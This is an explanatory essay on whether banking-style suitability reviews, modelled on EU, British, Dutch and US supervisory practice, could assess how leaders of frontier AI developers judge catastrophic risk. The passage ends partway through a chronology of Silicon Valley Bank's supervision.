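# Can suitability reviews judge an AI leader's safety judgment?

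## What does a suitability review check?

A suitability review is a regulator's assessment of whether a person may run or direct a regulated firm. Bankers usually call it a fit-and-proper test. When a bank in the European Union picks a new chief executive or director, a public supervisor examines that person's past, experience and finances, and can block the appointment or remove the person later. Regulators in some other industries, including aviation and nuclear power, make related checks on the people in charge.

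A newer question is whether such a review could work for the leaders of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The concern is catastrophic AI risk, the chance that an AI system causes or enables harm on the scale of mass deaths or lasting loss of human control. A few executives and directors at these companies decide whether a model is safe enough to train further or release. Specialists dispute the evidence behind these decisions, and people outside the company would suffer most of the harm from a bad one. Some of these executives have publicly warned of catastrophe, yet they took office without the kind of review that bankers face.

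European lawmakers faced a similar problem in banking after the financial crisis. Two EU agencies, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and the European Banking Authority (EBA), still cite that crisis to explain why supervisors should examine bankers. Their draft guidelines of 25 February 2026 describe boards that oversaw management poorly and seldom challenged it (ESMA and EBA, 2026). That weakness contributed to reckless risk-taking, which brought down individual firms and damaged the wider financial system. The comparison with AI is limited because supervisors can learn from many failed banks but have no AI catastrophe to study.

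The February draft shows how a review runs, from the first paperwork to removal from office. The consultation on the draft closed on 25 May 2026, and the EBA (2026) lists seventeen respondents, most of them banking associations. When it opened the consultation, the EBA (2026) said the new guidelines would repeal those of 2021 once they entered into force. In July 2026 it still marked the 2021 guidelines as in force, and no final version of the new ones seems to have been published by early December.

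Details of the suitability guidelines may still change. The EBA finished a companion set of guidelines, on internal governance, in the autumn of 2026. It loosened several provisions of that draft after complaints that they were too prescriptive, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's briefing *European Banking Authority Publishes Final Revised Guidelines On Internal Governance* (2026). The directive underlying both sets is more settled. It tightened the fit-and-proper rules, and member states had until 10 January 2026 to write it into national law, according to *CRD VI, final act* by Gide, another law firm.

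### Whom supervisors review, and when

The review covers every board member of a bank or investment firm. EU law defines the board broadly to include both the executives who direct the business and the non-executives who oversee them. The chief executive always counts as a member, even where national company law says otherwise. "Key function holders" are staff below the board who have significant influence over the firm's direction. At large firms, the supervisor also assesses the most important of these: the chief financial officer and the heads of the internal control functions, such as risk management and compliance.

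The firm assesses the candidate first and bears the main responsibility. It must satisfy itself that the candidate is suitable, normally before the appointment. The public supervisor then makes its own assessment. The supervisor is usually a national authority, but for the largest banks in the euro area it is the European Central Bank.

Countries differ on whether the supervisor reviews a person before or after they start work. ESMA and EBA acknowledge that reviewing people beforehand would ensure they are suitable from their first day, and that more uniform timing would be desirable within the banking union. They left the difference in place because they found national practices too fragmented to make the timing uniform. In countries that review afterwards, the firm has two weeks from the appointment to notify the supervisor.

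Under the draft, a large bank must apply at least 30 working days before a new executive or chair takes up the post, even where the formal review comes later. The supervisor first looks over the file. If it has a concern, it opens an "enhanced dialogue", in which it tells the bank the concern, asks for more information and hears how and by when the bank will deal with it. If it does not get the answers it needs, it may keep the candidate out of the post until it has decided. Thirty working days is about six weeks, while the full review may last four months, so an executive can already be in the job when the decision arrives.

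Suitability reviews continue after appointment. Significant firms must reassess their board members at least once a year and other firms every two years, and both must do so sooner if new facts come up. The supervisor also reassesses a person whenever it finds something during ordinary supervision that could affect their suitability.

### Honesty, competence and money

Reviewers everywhere tend to check whether a candidate is honest, can do the job and has sound finances.

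A conviction for insider dealing is the clearest kind of evidence against a person's honesty in a suitability review. A court has found that the person committed an offence of dishonesty in the same markets where they now want to work.

On competence, the relevant fact more often favours the candidate, such as six years in charge of a bank's corporate lending. ESMA and EBA tell reviewers to look at how senior the post was, how long the person held it, how complex the business was, what decisions the person could take and how many subordinates they had. Short spells in management are not enough by themselves for an executive role. A degree or a given number of years of experience doesn't prove competence either, because what someone learned in a job depends on the job.

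The European draft places financial soundness under reputation rather than under its own heading. Reviewers would consider a declaration of personal bankruptcy, as well as unpaid debts or loans large enough to endanger the candidate's finances. They also look at companies that the candidate owned or directed. If one went bankrupt, they ask whether the candidate contributed to the bankruptcy.

The draft also requires directors to have enough time for the work and, at significant firms, limits how many other directorships they may hold. Directors must show independence of mind, roughly the habit of forming and defending their own views. The board must have collective suitability, meaning that its members together know what the firm needs them to know.

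The competence criteria do include something close to a concern with disaster. Reviewers should consider a candidate's theoretical and practical experience of risk management, which the agencies describe as identifying, assessing, monitoring, controlling and mitigating the firm's main risks. But this is one entry in a list of ten, alongside accounting and data protection, and none of the ten concerns whether the candidate's past estimates of risk turned out to be right. Reviewers judge the experience mainly from posts held, training taken and conduct at work. A candidate can have years of such experience and a poor record of foreseeing trouble, and reviewers following the list have no particular reason to check for this.

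In the draft, the agencies also want a board to understand the AI applications its firm uses and their risks, and its members to know collectively what the EU's AI Act requires. This knowledge is useful for a bank that buys or runs AI tools, but it has little bearing on deciding whether to build a more capable model.

### How a reputation fails

Reviewers should presume that a candidate is honest and of good repute unless there are "objective and demonstrable grounds" to think otherwise. Most of the reputation test therefore consists of looking for such grounds, and ESMA and EBA list many places to look.

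Reviewers first check criminal and administrative records, especially for financial offences, fraud, tax crimes and breaches of company or consumer law. A conviction does not automatically bar a candidate. Reviewers weigh how serious the offence was, what penalty followed, how long ago it happened, how the person has behaved since and whether it is relevant to the new role. They also check sanctions lists and past findings by regulators and professional bodies. They consider any refused or revoked licence, the reasons for any dismissal from a position of trust and any evidence that the person was not open and cooperative with the authorities, and several small incidents can together count against a candidate.

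Other regulators consider the same kinds of evidence when deciding whether to ban someone. Mondaq's *FIG Top 5 At 5* (2026), a bulletin for financial lawyers, summarises guidance that the Central Bank of Ireland issued on 30 July 2026 on prohibition notices, which exclude individuals from financial posts. The decision-maker weighs, among other things, the person's previous supervisory, disciplinary, criminal and compliance record and the time since the events in question. The person gets to see the material and has a right to a hearing. Those protections make sense when someone may lose a career, but they favour evidence that is hard to contest, so a court judgment is more useful than a colleague's unease.

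A review can consider adverse facts that are not formal findings, including open investigations, credible reports from whistleblowers and serious allegations from a reliable source. When a firm reassesses a sitting director, ESMA and EBA warn that a lack of criminal convictions may not be enough to dismiss an allegation of wrongdoing. For money laundering, the draft also covers the sectors where a person has worked and the countries where close relatives have ties.

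Each of these routes still starts from adverse information that has already come to light, so a candidate passes on reputation if nobody has found or credibly alleged anything against them. This works tolerably well for fraud, which leaves victims and court files, but a habit of underrating rare dangers leaves no such evidence until one of those dangers occurs.

### From the file to the decision

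The firm collects certificates, references and a curriculum vitae, has the candidate fill in questionnaires and usually talks to them. It asks the candidate to declare conflicts of interest, checks what it can and writes down its own conclusion. A large bank then sends the supervisor a file consisting mainly of the suitability questionnaire, the curriculum vitae and the bank's internal assessment. The EBA consulted on technical standards for the minimum content of these documents alongside the guidelines, so that files from different countries would be comparable.

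The supervisor works mostly from these papers. It can also ask other authorities for information about the candidate, including past reviews that ended badly and applications the candidate withdrew. Interviews are optional. Supervisors should use them at large firms "where appropriate" and elsewhere according to risk, particularly when they already have serious concerns about someone. A candidate whose papers raise no concerns may never meet the supervisor. Supervisors may also observe board meetings, which is the closest the procedure comes to watching a director at work.

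A supervisor has at most four months from the notification to decide. Time spent waiting for documents or a hearing doesn't count towards this limit, but the supervisor should still decide within six months. When a new bank applies for a licence, the supervisor reviews its board as part of the application. It then has six months from when the application is complete, and no more than twelve months from when it received the application.

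Where national law or the supervisor's own procedure allows it, a candidate counts as approved if the deadline passes without a refusal. If the supervisor finds a shortcoming, its mildest response is to require training for one director or the whole board. It can also make the firm reassign tasks among the directors so that a person weak in one area is not in charge of it. More severely, it can require the firm to drop the candidate or replace a sitting member, or it can remove a member directly. It can also impose penalties and, as a last resort, withdraw the firm's licence.

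A director can be removed without having committed a crime. If a bank breaks a prudential rule, the supervisor may conclude that a director is no longer suitable, provided it shows, after due process, that the director failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position to prevent or stop the breach. This is a judgment about how a leader handled a known danger, but it comes after the breach and is possible only if a rule already covered that danger.

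### Who has to prove what

If the supervisor concludes that a candidate's suitability is not sufficiently proven, it should object to the appointment or withhold approval, unless the firm can remedy the shortcoming. If the firm does not send enough information, the supervisor should tell it either that the person cannot take the post or that the decision is negative.

So the firm and its candidate bear the burden of proving the candidate's competence. This is consistent with the presumption of good repute because that presumption applies to honesty, which reviewers assume until they have a reason to doubt it.

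Suppose a regulator used these rules unchanged to assess how the chief executive of a frontier AI developer weighs the chance of a catastrophe. If it treated this as part of reputation, a chief executive with no adverse findings would pass, however lightly they took the danger. If it treated this as part of competence, the company would have to prove that its chief executive weighs such dangers well, and nobody has agreed on what would count as proof. A strict regulator would then have to refuse nearly everyone, while a lenient one would probably rely on credentials and approve people for having held senior jobs in the same industry.

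## What is safety judgment, and why do honesty and competence not guarantee it?

Safety judgment is how well a leader handles the risk of serious harm when the evidence is incomplete. It has four parts: recognising the hazard, estimating its probability, deciding how much risk is acceptable, and acting on that decision even when it requires sacrifice. A leader who does three of these well can still make a disastrous decision by failing at the other.

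### The four parts

A leader who knows the hazard can explain how the harm would come about. For a new AI model, the leader might explain how it could help someone build a biological weapon and which tests would reveal this. A regulator can check this factual knowledge much as bank supervisors check competence, by asking questions and comparing the leader's answers with those of the firm's safety staff.

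The probability of the harm is also a factual matter, but it is much harder to check. The space shuttle is an extreme case. Richard Feynman, a physicist who investigated the 1986 loss of Challenger, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ran from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher probabilities and managers the lower ones. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman allowed that the managers might have sincerely believed their figure, in which case a test of honesty would have found nothing wrong. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, so the engineers' estimates were far closer.

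Regulators can't wait for that kind of answer about AI, and in the meantime a clean record is weak evidence of good safety judgment. Suppose a company releases 100 models without a disaster. If each release carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the company would still have about a 90 percent chance of avoiding one across all 100. At 1 in 100,000, that chance would be 99.9 percent, so the record fits both estimates almost equally well. A regulator can instead test a leader's predictions about more frequent events, such as whether outside testers will get past a safeguard within a month. These predictions can show whether the leader is well calibrated, meaning that the leader's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. But a leader who is well calibrated on frequent events may still be badly wrong about catastrophes.

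How much risk to accept is a question of values. Risk appetite is the amount of risk a person is willing to accept for an expected gain, and two people who agree on every fact can have very different appetites. Some facts still matter, including the likely size of the gain and how often the company will take the risk. If a company makes ten releases a year, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the chance of a disaster that year is about 1 in 100. A regulator can find out what limit a leader uses and whether the leader has considered how repeated risks add up, but it can't establish by investigation that the limit is right.

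Whether a leader acts on the answer is a matter of conduct. A regulator can check this if the leader wrote down the estimate and the limit before the decision. The most useful cases are those in which stopping would have hurt the company, since almost anyone will cancel a release when the company loses nothing by it.

### Four leaders and one release

Four hypothetical chief executives are deciding whether to release the same AI model. All four are honest and experienced, and would pass the reviews that bankers face. Each compares the estimated chance of a disaster with the highest chance they would accept.

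| Leader | Estimated chance | Highest acceptable chance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | Releases |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Refuses |
| C | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Releases |
| D | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Releases because a rival is ahead |

A and B agree about the danger and differ only in how much risk they will accept. The estimated risk is half of A's limit and ten times B's. An interview about the technical evidence would not reveal this difference, however expert the interviewer. A reviewer would need each person's written limit, or a series of earlier decisions showing the estimated risk at which each of them stopped. Asking what benefit A expects from the model would also help, because if A thinks it will save many lives, part of the disagreement with B may be factual.

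C has the same limit as B but thinks the model is a hundred times safer. To expose this, a reviewer would compare C's risk estimate with those of the company's safety team and of outside testers who saw the same results. The reviewer could then ask C which routes to disaster the others were overrating, and why. C might have overlooked one, which would be a failure to know the hazard. A gap between the estimates doesn't prove C wrong, especially since specialists disagree widely about the size of AI risk. It would be more worrying if C's risk estimates tended to fall as release dates approached.

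D's estimate and limit both support refusing. D can be open about this and tell the board that the company must not fall behind. A dated record of the estimate and limit, together with the minutes of the meeting where they were overridden, would expose D.

D has a possible defence. Suppose the chance of a disaster across the whole industry is 3 in 1,000 if D holds back and a careless rival takes the lead, but 2.5 in 1,000 if D releases. Releasing then reduces the total danger, even though the model itself is dangerous. A reviewer could check whether D made this calculation before the rival pulled ahead, and whether D has ever let the same reasoning count against a release. Someone who uses this argument only when it favours releasing is probably responding to the competition.

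A, C and D all release the same model. If no disaster follows, a reviewer could not tell from the outcome which of them had a high limit, which had a low estimate and which had ignored their own conclusion.

### Does expertise make leaders cautious?

If people who understood a danger also kept further away from it, a regulator could test for competence and get caution as well. Banking is a test case for this because many reformers blamed the 2008 crisis on directors who did not understand finance.

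Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2007–2008 financial crisis and performed worse during it.

The working paper behind the article, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), covers listed US commercial banks, savings institutions and investment banks with more than $1 billion in assets. The sample includes between 193 and 322 of them in each year from 2003 to 2008. The authors counted independent directors as experts if they had worked at a financial institution, held a finance job at another kind of company, taught finance or a related subject, or invested professionally. About a quarter of independent directors qualified, including two of the twelve at JP Morgan Chase.

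Minton and colleagues then used regressions to compare banks, controlling for size, capital, board structure and other features. They measured market risk by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. Before the crisis, share prices moved more at banks with a higher share of experts, but the difference was small. Among the larger half of the banks, a ten percentage point higher share of experts was associated with daily volatility about 0.03 percentage points higher. Average daily volatility for the whole sample was about 1.6 percent. Large banks with more experts also held less capital against losses, although they did not lend more against real estate.

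The differences during the crisis were larger. The average bank's stock lost 40 percent between January 2007 and December 2008. If a bank's proportion of experts was one standard deviation higher, roughly a typical difference between banks, its stock lost about 5 percentage points more. This result was no longer statistically significant across the full sample once the authors controlled for each bank's loans, deposits and mortgage securities. It did hold among the larger banks, where a proportion of experts ten percentage points higher was associated with returns almost 4 percentage points lower.

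This doesn't prove that the experts caused the losses. Banks that already wanted more risk may have recruited more experts, and Minton and colleagues accept that their method can't rule this out. But they found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked experts to approve strategies already chosen.

In a summary of the paper published under the same title, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2011) suggested two explanations and left both for later research. Experts may have favoured risk because they knew that shareholders gain most from it and had a duty to those shareholders. Or they may have been more willing to use complex products because they were familiar with them. Directors serving shareholders in this way would resemble A, who has a high limit, while directors reassured by familiarity might be closer to C, who has a low estimate. A reviewer could not tell them apart from a list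 of their qualifications.

Fernandes and Fich (2009) reached the opposite conclusion about the same crisis in *Does Financial Experience Help Banks during Credit Crises?* They studied 398 US banks and measured expertise by the average number of years that outside directors had worked in the financial sector. Banks whose outside directors averaged 3.8 more years of experience (one standard deviation) had share returns about 4 percentage points higher during the crisis. These banks were also about 1.5 percentage points less likely to fail, compared with an overall failure rate of roughly 3 percent.

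Both groups used the same database of directors, so their different definitions of expertise probably explain part of the conflict. Minton and colleagues count a finance professor as an expert, but the same professor may add no years to Fernandes and Fich's measure. Only 12 percent of the experts in the Minton sample were commercial bankers. Perhaps long experience of banks helps when general financial knowledge doesn't. However, according to the table of studies in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (Hau, Radach and Thum, 2024), a later article by Fernandes and Fich on 479 US banks found clear benefits from experience inside the bank but no clear effect from financial experience gained elsewhere.

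Evidence from Germany is also divided. Hau and colleagues describe earlier research that scored the boards of 29 large German banks on 14 facts about their members' education and their financial and management experience. The banks with higher-scoring boards lost less in the crisis. Most of the later studies Hau and colleagues reviewed also linked competence to better performance, although they acknowledge that this is not direct evidence of cause. But Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, found that among 200 German cooperative banks, those with more financial expertise on their boards took more risk and performed no better. De Haan and Vlahu (2013) surveyed the wider research on bank governance in *Corporate governance of banks* and judged the results inconclusive.

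So a regulator has no good reason to assume that expert directors will be either cautious or reckless. Even this conclusion needs to be applied to AI with care, because the American studies concern outside directors, who oversee a bank's managers, while the chief executive of an AI company may decide on a release personally. The studies also measure share prices and bank failures in a single financial crisis, which are very different from a catastrophe that kills many people.

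Banks also have unusual reasons to take risks. De Haan and Vlahu explain that insured depositors have little reason to demand higher interest from a risky bank, so the bank can fund risky investments cheaply. A very large bank can also expect the government to rescue it. AI companies have no deposit insurance, but their owners, like bank owners, would not bear most of the harm that a serious failure caused to everyone else. An expert who serves the owners faithfully could therefore still accept too much risk for the public. The bank studies make this plausible for AI companies but do not show how large the effect would be.

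### Who should set the limit?

A and B disagree about how much danger other people should bear for a product that A's and B's own companies will profit from. Neither they nor an official who reviews appointments has any special right to settle this. Many people would say that the public should decide it through a legislature. On this view, a reviewer should test whether leaders keep to a limit that others have set, and should not assess how much risk they would personally accept.

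A legal limit on risk would make the review much simpler. If the limit were 1 in 10,000, A and D would both break it by releasing the model, and the reviewer would not need to decide whether A's values were acceptable. The regulator would also be less likely to run into legal restrictions on penalising opinions. C would still pass, because a legal limit on risk does not establish how to estimate it.

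Some evidence from banking suggests that formal limits are useful. *Risk governance*, a study of US bank holding companies, found that those whose boards adopted risk appetite practices after regulators intervened performed significantly better. This finding is an association and concerns financial performance, so it only modestly supports using limits to prevent catastrophes.

A reviewer can't test adherence to a limit that doesn't exist, and no legislature or international body appears to have set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe for training or releasing a frontier model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to describe their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. These thresholds concern what a model can do, so A and B could both observe them while accepting very different chances of disaster. Governments may yet agree on a firmer limit, so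 a regulator designing a review would need to check whether one exists by then.

Until they do, the leaders' own limits will decide what gets released. I don't think this justifies letting reviewers substitute theirs.

A reviewer who rejected A for accepting a 1 in 500 chance would be setting national risk policy through individual appointments. The reviewer could instead ask each leader to state a limit before the decision and then check whether the leader kept to it. This would catch D but not A, though it would show legislators A's figure so they could decide whether the public should accept that risk.

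Any limit, public or private, also gives a leader who wants to release a model a reason to lower the risk estimate. If B badly wanted to release the model, B could comply by cutting the estimated risk to a tenth. The estimates of NASA's managers and engineers differed by a factor of 1,000. Testing whether a leader keeps to a limit is therefore weak evidence if the leader also supplies the estimate, and someone with no stake in the release would need to produce or check it.

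## Have financial supervisors managed to judge executives' judgment?

Before the 2008 crisis, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) checked that a bank had suitable systems and controls and left the big decisions to the bank's managers. The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said in a speech on 12 March 2009 that the regulator had not seen it as its job to question a bank's overall strategy or to ask which risks might emerge later. The trade site Risk.net reported his remarks in *People should be frightened of FSA, says Sants*.

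Sants promised that the FSA would "make judgments on the judgments of senior management" and step in when it thought their decisions threatened its objectives. In extracts published by the law firm Katten, he called this a fundamental change for supervisors, who had relied only on observable facts and would now also act on judgments about the future.

Supervisors can observe how much capital a bank had at the end of last quarter, but they have to judge whether its lenders would stop funding it if house prices fell, and they can get that wrong as easily as a banker can. Sants accepted that some of the FSA's judgments would look mistaken with hindsight and that aggressive intervention could stifle innovation. He planned to hire 280 more specialists and supervisors by the end of 2009, an increase of 30 percent, and to test the supervisors he already had.

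He advised bankers to understand at all times the circumstances in which their firm would fail. An interviewer could usefully ask a chief executive to describe those circumstances and compare the answer with the risk department's. This would test whether the executive recognises the hazard, but a good answer wouldn't prove that the executive would give up profit to avoid it.

### The FSA's interviews

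The FSA announced in December 2008 that it would start interviewing candidates for key posts, according to the law firm CMS. It expected to interview every prospective chair, chief executive, finance director and risk director at the firms whose failure would do the most damage. It interviewed 51 people in the first six months, and a number of applications were withdrawn after the interview.

The withdrawals suggest that the interviews had some effect, since the paperwork alone had not stopped these candidates. It is hard to say more, because CMS does not give the number of withdrawals or the reasons for them. A candidate who knew too little about liquidity would have had as much cause to withdraw as one who was careless about it. A withdrawal also leaves no published decision to examine. No one can find out how the people who withdrew would have run their banks, so the FSA could not check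 whether it had turned away the right ones.

The FSA also wanted non-executive directors to challenge managers more. Sants said in May 2009 that this would require people with a different mindset, and the FSA had concluded that directors' attitudes and competence needed to change more than board structure did.

By November he wanted to go further. In a speech quoted in Corporate Law and Governance's blog post *UK* (2009), he argued that the fit-and-proper regime should determine whether an executive could set a strong ethical framework and foster the right culture. He conceded that no single culture was ideal and that every culture probably had good and bad aspects. Supervisors would therefore have had to predict an executive's influence on thousands of employees without an agreed description of the culture they wanted.

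### When is a bad decision punishable?

The FSA soon had to apply its new approach to a decision that had already gone wrong. Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) led the takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in 2007, and the British government had to rescue RBS a year later. The information RBS obtained from ABN AMRO before bidding filled two lever arch folders and a CD.

In its 2011 report on the bank's failure, the FSA explained that it could not punish a commercial decision just because it was wrong. It would have had to show that the process behind the decision was clearly deficient, or that no reasonable person would have made the decision. There was no accepted standard for how much checking a contested takeover needed, so the FSA had little to measure the bank's efforts against. A regulator reviewing the release of an AI model would have the same problem wherever developers have not agreed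 how much testing is enough.

Two years later, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of MPs and peers, called the whole system for approving bankers "a complex and confused mess". Senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming they did not know what was going on or that decisions had been collective. At HBOS, another bank that failed in 2008, the FSA fined and banned the head of corporate lending but took no such action against the chief executives he had worked for.

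The commission recommended assigning each important responsibility to a named person. Parliament legislated for this in 2013, and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime began for banks in March 2016. By then two bodies had replaced the FSA: the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

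Every senior manager now has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map of who is responsible for what. The regulators approve senior managers before they start. The firm itself must certify each year that less senior staff who could do significant harm are fit for their jobs.

If a firm breaks a rule, the regulators can penalise the senior manager responsible for that part of the business. They must show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the breach, which is much the same test as in the EU draft. The 2013 law would have made managers prove that they had taken such steps, as the commission wanted, but Parliament moved the burden of proof to the regulators in 2016.

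A case at the bank TSB shows what kind of failure can breach this duty. TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 because he had not made sure that the bank obtained enough assurance that its main supplier was ready to run the platform.

The PRA's decision on Abarca comes close to a ruling on safety judgment. He faced an uncertain danger and a deadline, and the PRA decided that he had accepted weak evidence that the danger was under control. But rules on managing suppliers already existed, and the PRA acted five years after the failure. If the platform had happened to work, the PRA probably would not have penalised him for accepting the same evidence.

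The 2013 law also created a criminal offence for senior managers whose decisions cause a bank to fail, with a maximum sentence of seven years. The prosecution must prove that the manager knew the decision could bring the bank down, and that the manager's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected. Requiring knowledge is understandable in criminal law, but it excludes executives who never noticed the danger, even though theirs is the worst failure to recognise a hazard.

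### Independence of mind

European reviewers also try to assess a more personal quality, independence of mind. In their 2026 draft, ESMA and EBA define it as a pattern of behaviour that shows mainly in how a director discusses and decides things with the rest of the board. Every director needs it. They distinguish it from formal independence, which means having no ties to the bank that could influence a director. A director without such ties may still be unable to stand up to colleagues.

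Reviewers look for directors who can present a view, critically assess and challenge other directors' proposals, question the executives and resist groupthink, the tendency of a close group to agree too readily. In judging these behavioural skills, reviewers are to take account of a person's past and ongoing behaviour, particularly inside the bank.

That instruction suits a director who has been on the board for years. The reviewer can read the minutes, ask colleagues and perhaps watch a meeting, though even good minutes may record that the board approved a loan but not who had doubts. For an outside candidate, the reviewer must rely on references and on what the candidate did elsewhere.

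Watching a board meeting avoids some of these problems, but a director who knows that a supervisor is in the room has a reason to ask more questions than usual. ESMA and EBA present observation mainly as a way to assess how well the board functions as a whole, and a few meetings may be enough for that. To learn how one director handles a rare danger, a supervisor would need to be present when such a danger came up.

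A director can also show independence of mind while arguing for the wrong decision. Suppose a company's safety team wants to delay an AI model, and one director opposes the delay while another supports it. Both have formed a view and defended it under pressure, so a reviewer following the European criteria could give them equal credit. Reviewers can use the criteria to find directors who never challenge anyone, but not to tell whether a director challenges the right things.

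In its *EBF comments to the ESMA/EBA draft joint GLs* (2026), the European Banking Federation, the industry's lobby group, agrees that independent views are essential in a non-executive director. But it argues that past conduct can only hint at this quality, which becomes visible once the person takes part in board deliberations. It fears that requiring banks to document predictions about a candidate's behaviour will reduce the assessment of character and experience to filling in a form.

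The federation has an interest in lighter rules, but this objection is reasonable. It also supports reviewing directors again after a year or two in office, when there is some behaviour to examine. The federation seems unenthusiastic about such reviews, since it also complains that the draft's provisions on reassessment risk becoming a checklist.

The federation is less persuasive on former executives. ESMA and EBA treat it as a possible conflict of interest when a chief executive becomes chair, or takes another non-executive seat, within three years of stepping down. The federation replies that a former executive's interests are fully aligned with the company's. That might reassure shareholders, but not people outside the company who would be harmed by a decision that benefited its owners. According to A&O Shearman, the EBA has already softened the related rules by narrowing the treatment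 of former chief executives and shortening the waiting period in the final version of the companion guidelines on internal governance.

### How European supervisors define judgement

An annex to the European draft lists sixteen skills that banks should consider when they assess directors, including "judgement". A person with this skill can weigh data and different courses of action and reach a logical conclusion. They also understand the essential issues and can see beyond their own area of responsibility, especially when a problem might endanger the bank's survival.

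This definition concerns reasoning and, like the draft's criteria for competence, leaves out whether the person's past estimates were right. Someone can reason logically from a bad estimate. NASA's managers could have met this definition while believing that a shuttle would fail once in 100,000 flights. The danger that ESMA and EBA single out is also a danger to the firm, but an AI company could survive a decision that did great harm to other people.

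Another passage in the annex is closer to safety judgment, although ESMA and EBA placed it under "customer and quality-oriented". It describes a director who withholds consent from a product or investment when the board does not understand the basic assumptions well enough to gauge the risks. A reviewer could look for this in a director's conduct record by asking when the director last refused something for that reason and what happened next.

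Other skills in the annex could favour a different kind of person. The annex describes a decisive director as one who acts promptly, a loyal one as identifying with the company, and a persuasive one as having a strong personality and standing firm. These skills can all be useful in a bank, and the annex also lists receptiveness to criticism, which balances some of them. But an executive who pushed a dangerous product through a hesitant board might score well on all three.

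### The Dutch approach

Dutch supervisors explicitly assess the quality of directors' decisions. Under a joint policy rule from 2012, the Dutch central bank and the country's financial markets authority assess directors on four subjects. One is balanced and consistent decision-making, which includes giving proper weight to the interests of customers and others affected by the firm. The other three are running an organisation, knowing its products and markets, and keeping its operations under control.

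A reviewer can check whether a director's decisions are consistent. If the director rejected one loan because the borrower had too much debt and approved another for a borrower with more, the reviewer can ask what was different. The director may have a good answer. Balance is harder to check because it depends on how much weight each interest deserves, which is partly a question of values.

The central bank also began supervising behaviour and culture after the crisis, with organisational psychologists on its staff. Its teams read board papers, survey employees, interview directors and sit in on meetings. They look for patterns such as a chief executive whom nobody contradicts, or a board that discusses a large decision only after managers have in effect made it. They aim to get the firm to change such habits before they cause losses.

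This work is probably easier than a suitability review. The psychologists study a group over weeks and can talk to many people who have seen it make decisions. They also don't have to declare one person unfit, so directors have less reason to see their questions as a threat to their careers. An AI regulator might learn more from this kind of study than from an interview with the chief executive, although the findings would be harder to use as grounds for removing someone.

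Candidates and firms complained about Dutch suitability reviews, and in 2016 an external committee chaired by the law professor Annetje Ottow examined them. It recommended a more transparent process with better safeguards for candidates. The committee assessed the fairness and quality of the procedure, not whether the directors who passed went on to make better decisions.

### Can a director pass a test on a new risk and still misjudge it?

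While some supervisors were trying to assess behaviour, many also added new subjects to the test of competence. The 2026 European draft lists fourteen areas that a bank's board must collectively understand, including information technology and security, the EU's AI Act and digital resilience rules, and environmental and social risks such as climate change.

ESMA and EBA apply collective suitability separately to the executives and to the non-executives who oversee them. They also want enough members who understand each area to discuss decisions properly. This is sensible, because if only one director understands a risk, the others can accept or reject that director's opinion but can hardly test it. By the same reasoning, adding a single safety expert to an AI company's board would not be enough.

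The draft says each director, not just the board as a whole, should have an appropriate understanding of all fourteen areas, including those for which someone else is responsible. The European Banking Federation objects that this would in effect require every director to know complicated technical laws in detail. It wants the knowledge requirement to remain collective and warns that the pool of qualified candidates, including women, could shrink.

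The federation probably overstates the burden, since the draft asks for understanding in proportion to a director's responsibilities. But it is right that filling a bank's board with people who can all discuss the AI Act may leave fewer seats for people with different experience. ESMA and EBA themselves value diversity as a protection against groupthink.

Knowledge of a new risk is much easier to test than judgment about it. Suppose two directors of a mortgage lender have taken the same course on climate change and can both explain how often a certain valley is likely to flood, so an examiner would give them both full marks. One opposes thirty-year loans to people buying houses there. The other supports them because the lender intends to sell the loans within five years, leaving somebody else with the losses.

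They differ over how much harm the bank may pass on to other people. To discover this difference, a reviewer would have to ask them how they would decide on the loan, or look at how they had voted on similar ones. A course can fill a gap in knowledge within months, and ESMA and EBA suggest six months of tailored training for some directors whom the bank did not choose itself. A course would probably not change the second director's mind, because that director already understands the flood risk.

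Knowledge is still worth testing, because directors who do not understand a danger can recognise it only by luck. But adding topics to the test does not help supervisors assess the later parts of safety judgment.

### What US supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

The United States relies less on approving individual bankers and more on rating each bank's management as a whole. Examiners score management from 1 (best) to 5, alongside capital, liquidity and other matters. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, on 10 March 2023 is a useful test because the Federal Reserve published an unusually frank account of how it had supervised the bank.

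The bank had taken in huge deposits during the technology boom and put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, those bonds lost value. Most of the deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew more than $40 billion.

This danger was well understood. The Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement", in which senior leaders did not manage basic interest rate and liquidity risk and the board did not hold them to account. The Federal Reserve also faulted its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough.

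The review's chronology shows how slowly the supervisors' opinion of the managers changed. They had rated management satisfactory while the bank was growing quickly.

| Date | What the supervisors did |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Told the bank of serious weaknesses in how it managed liquidity |
| May 2022 | Criticised its board oversight, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Lowered the management rating to "fair", or 3, and rated the parent company's governance and controls deficient |
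| November 2022 | Criticised how it modelled interest rate risk |
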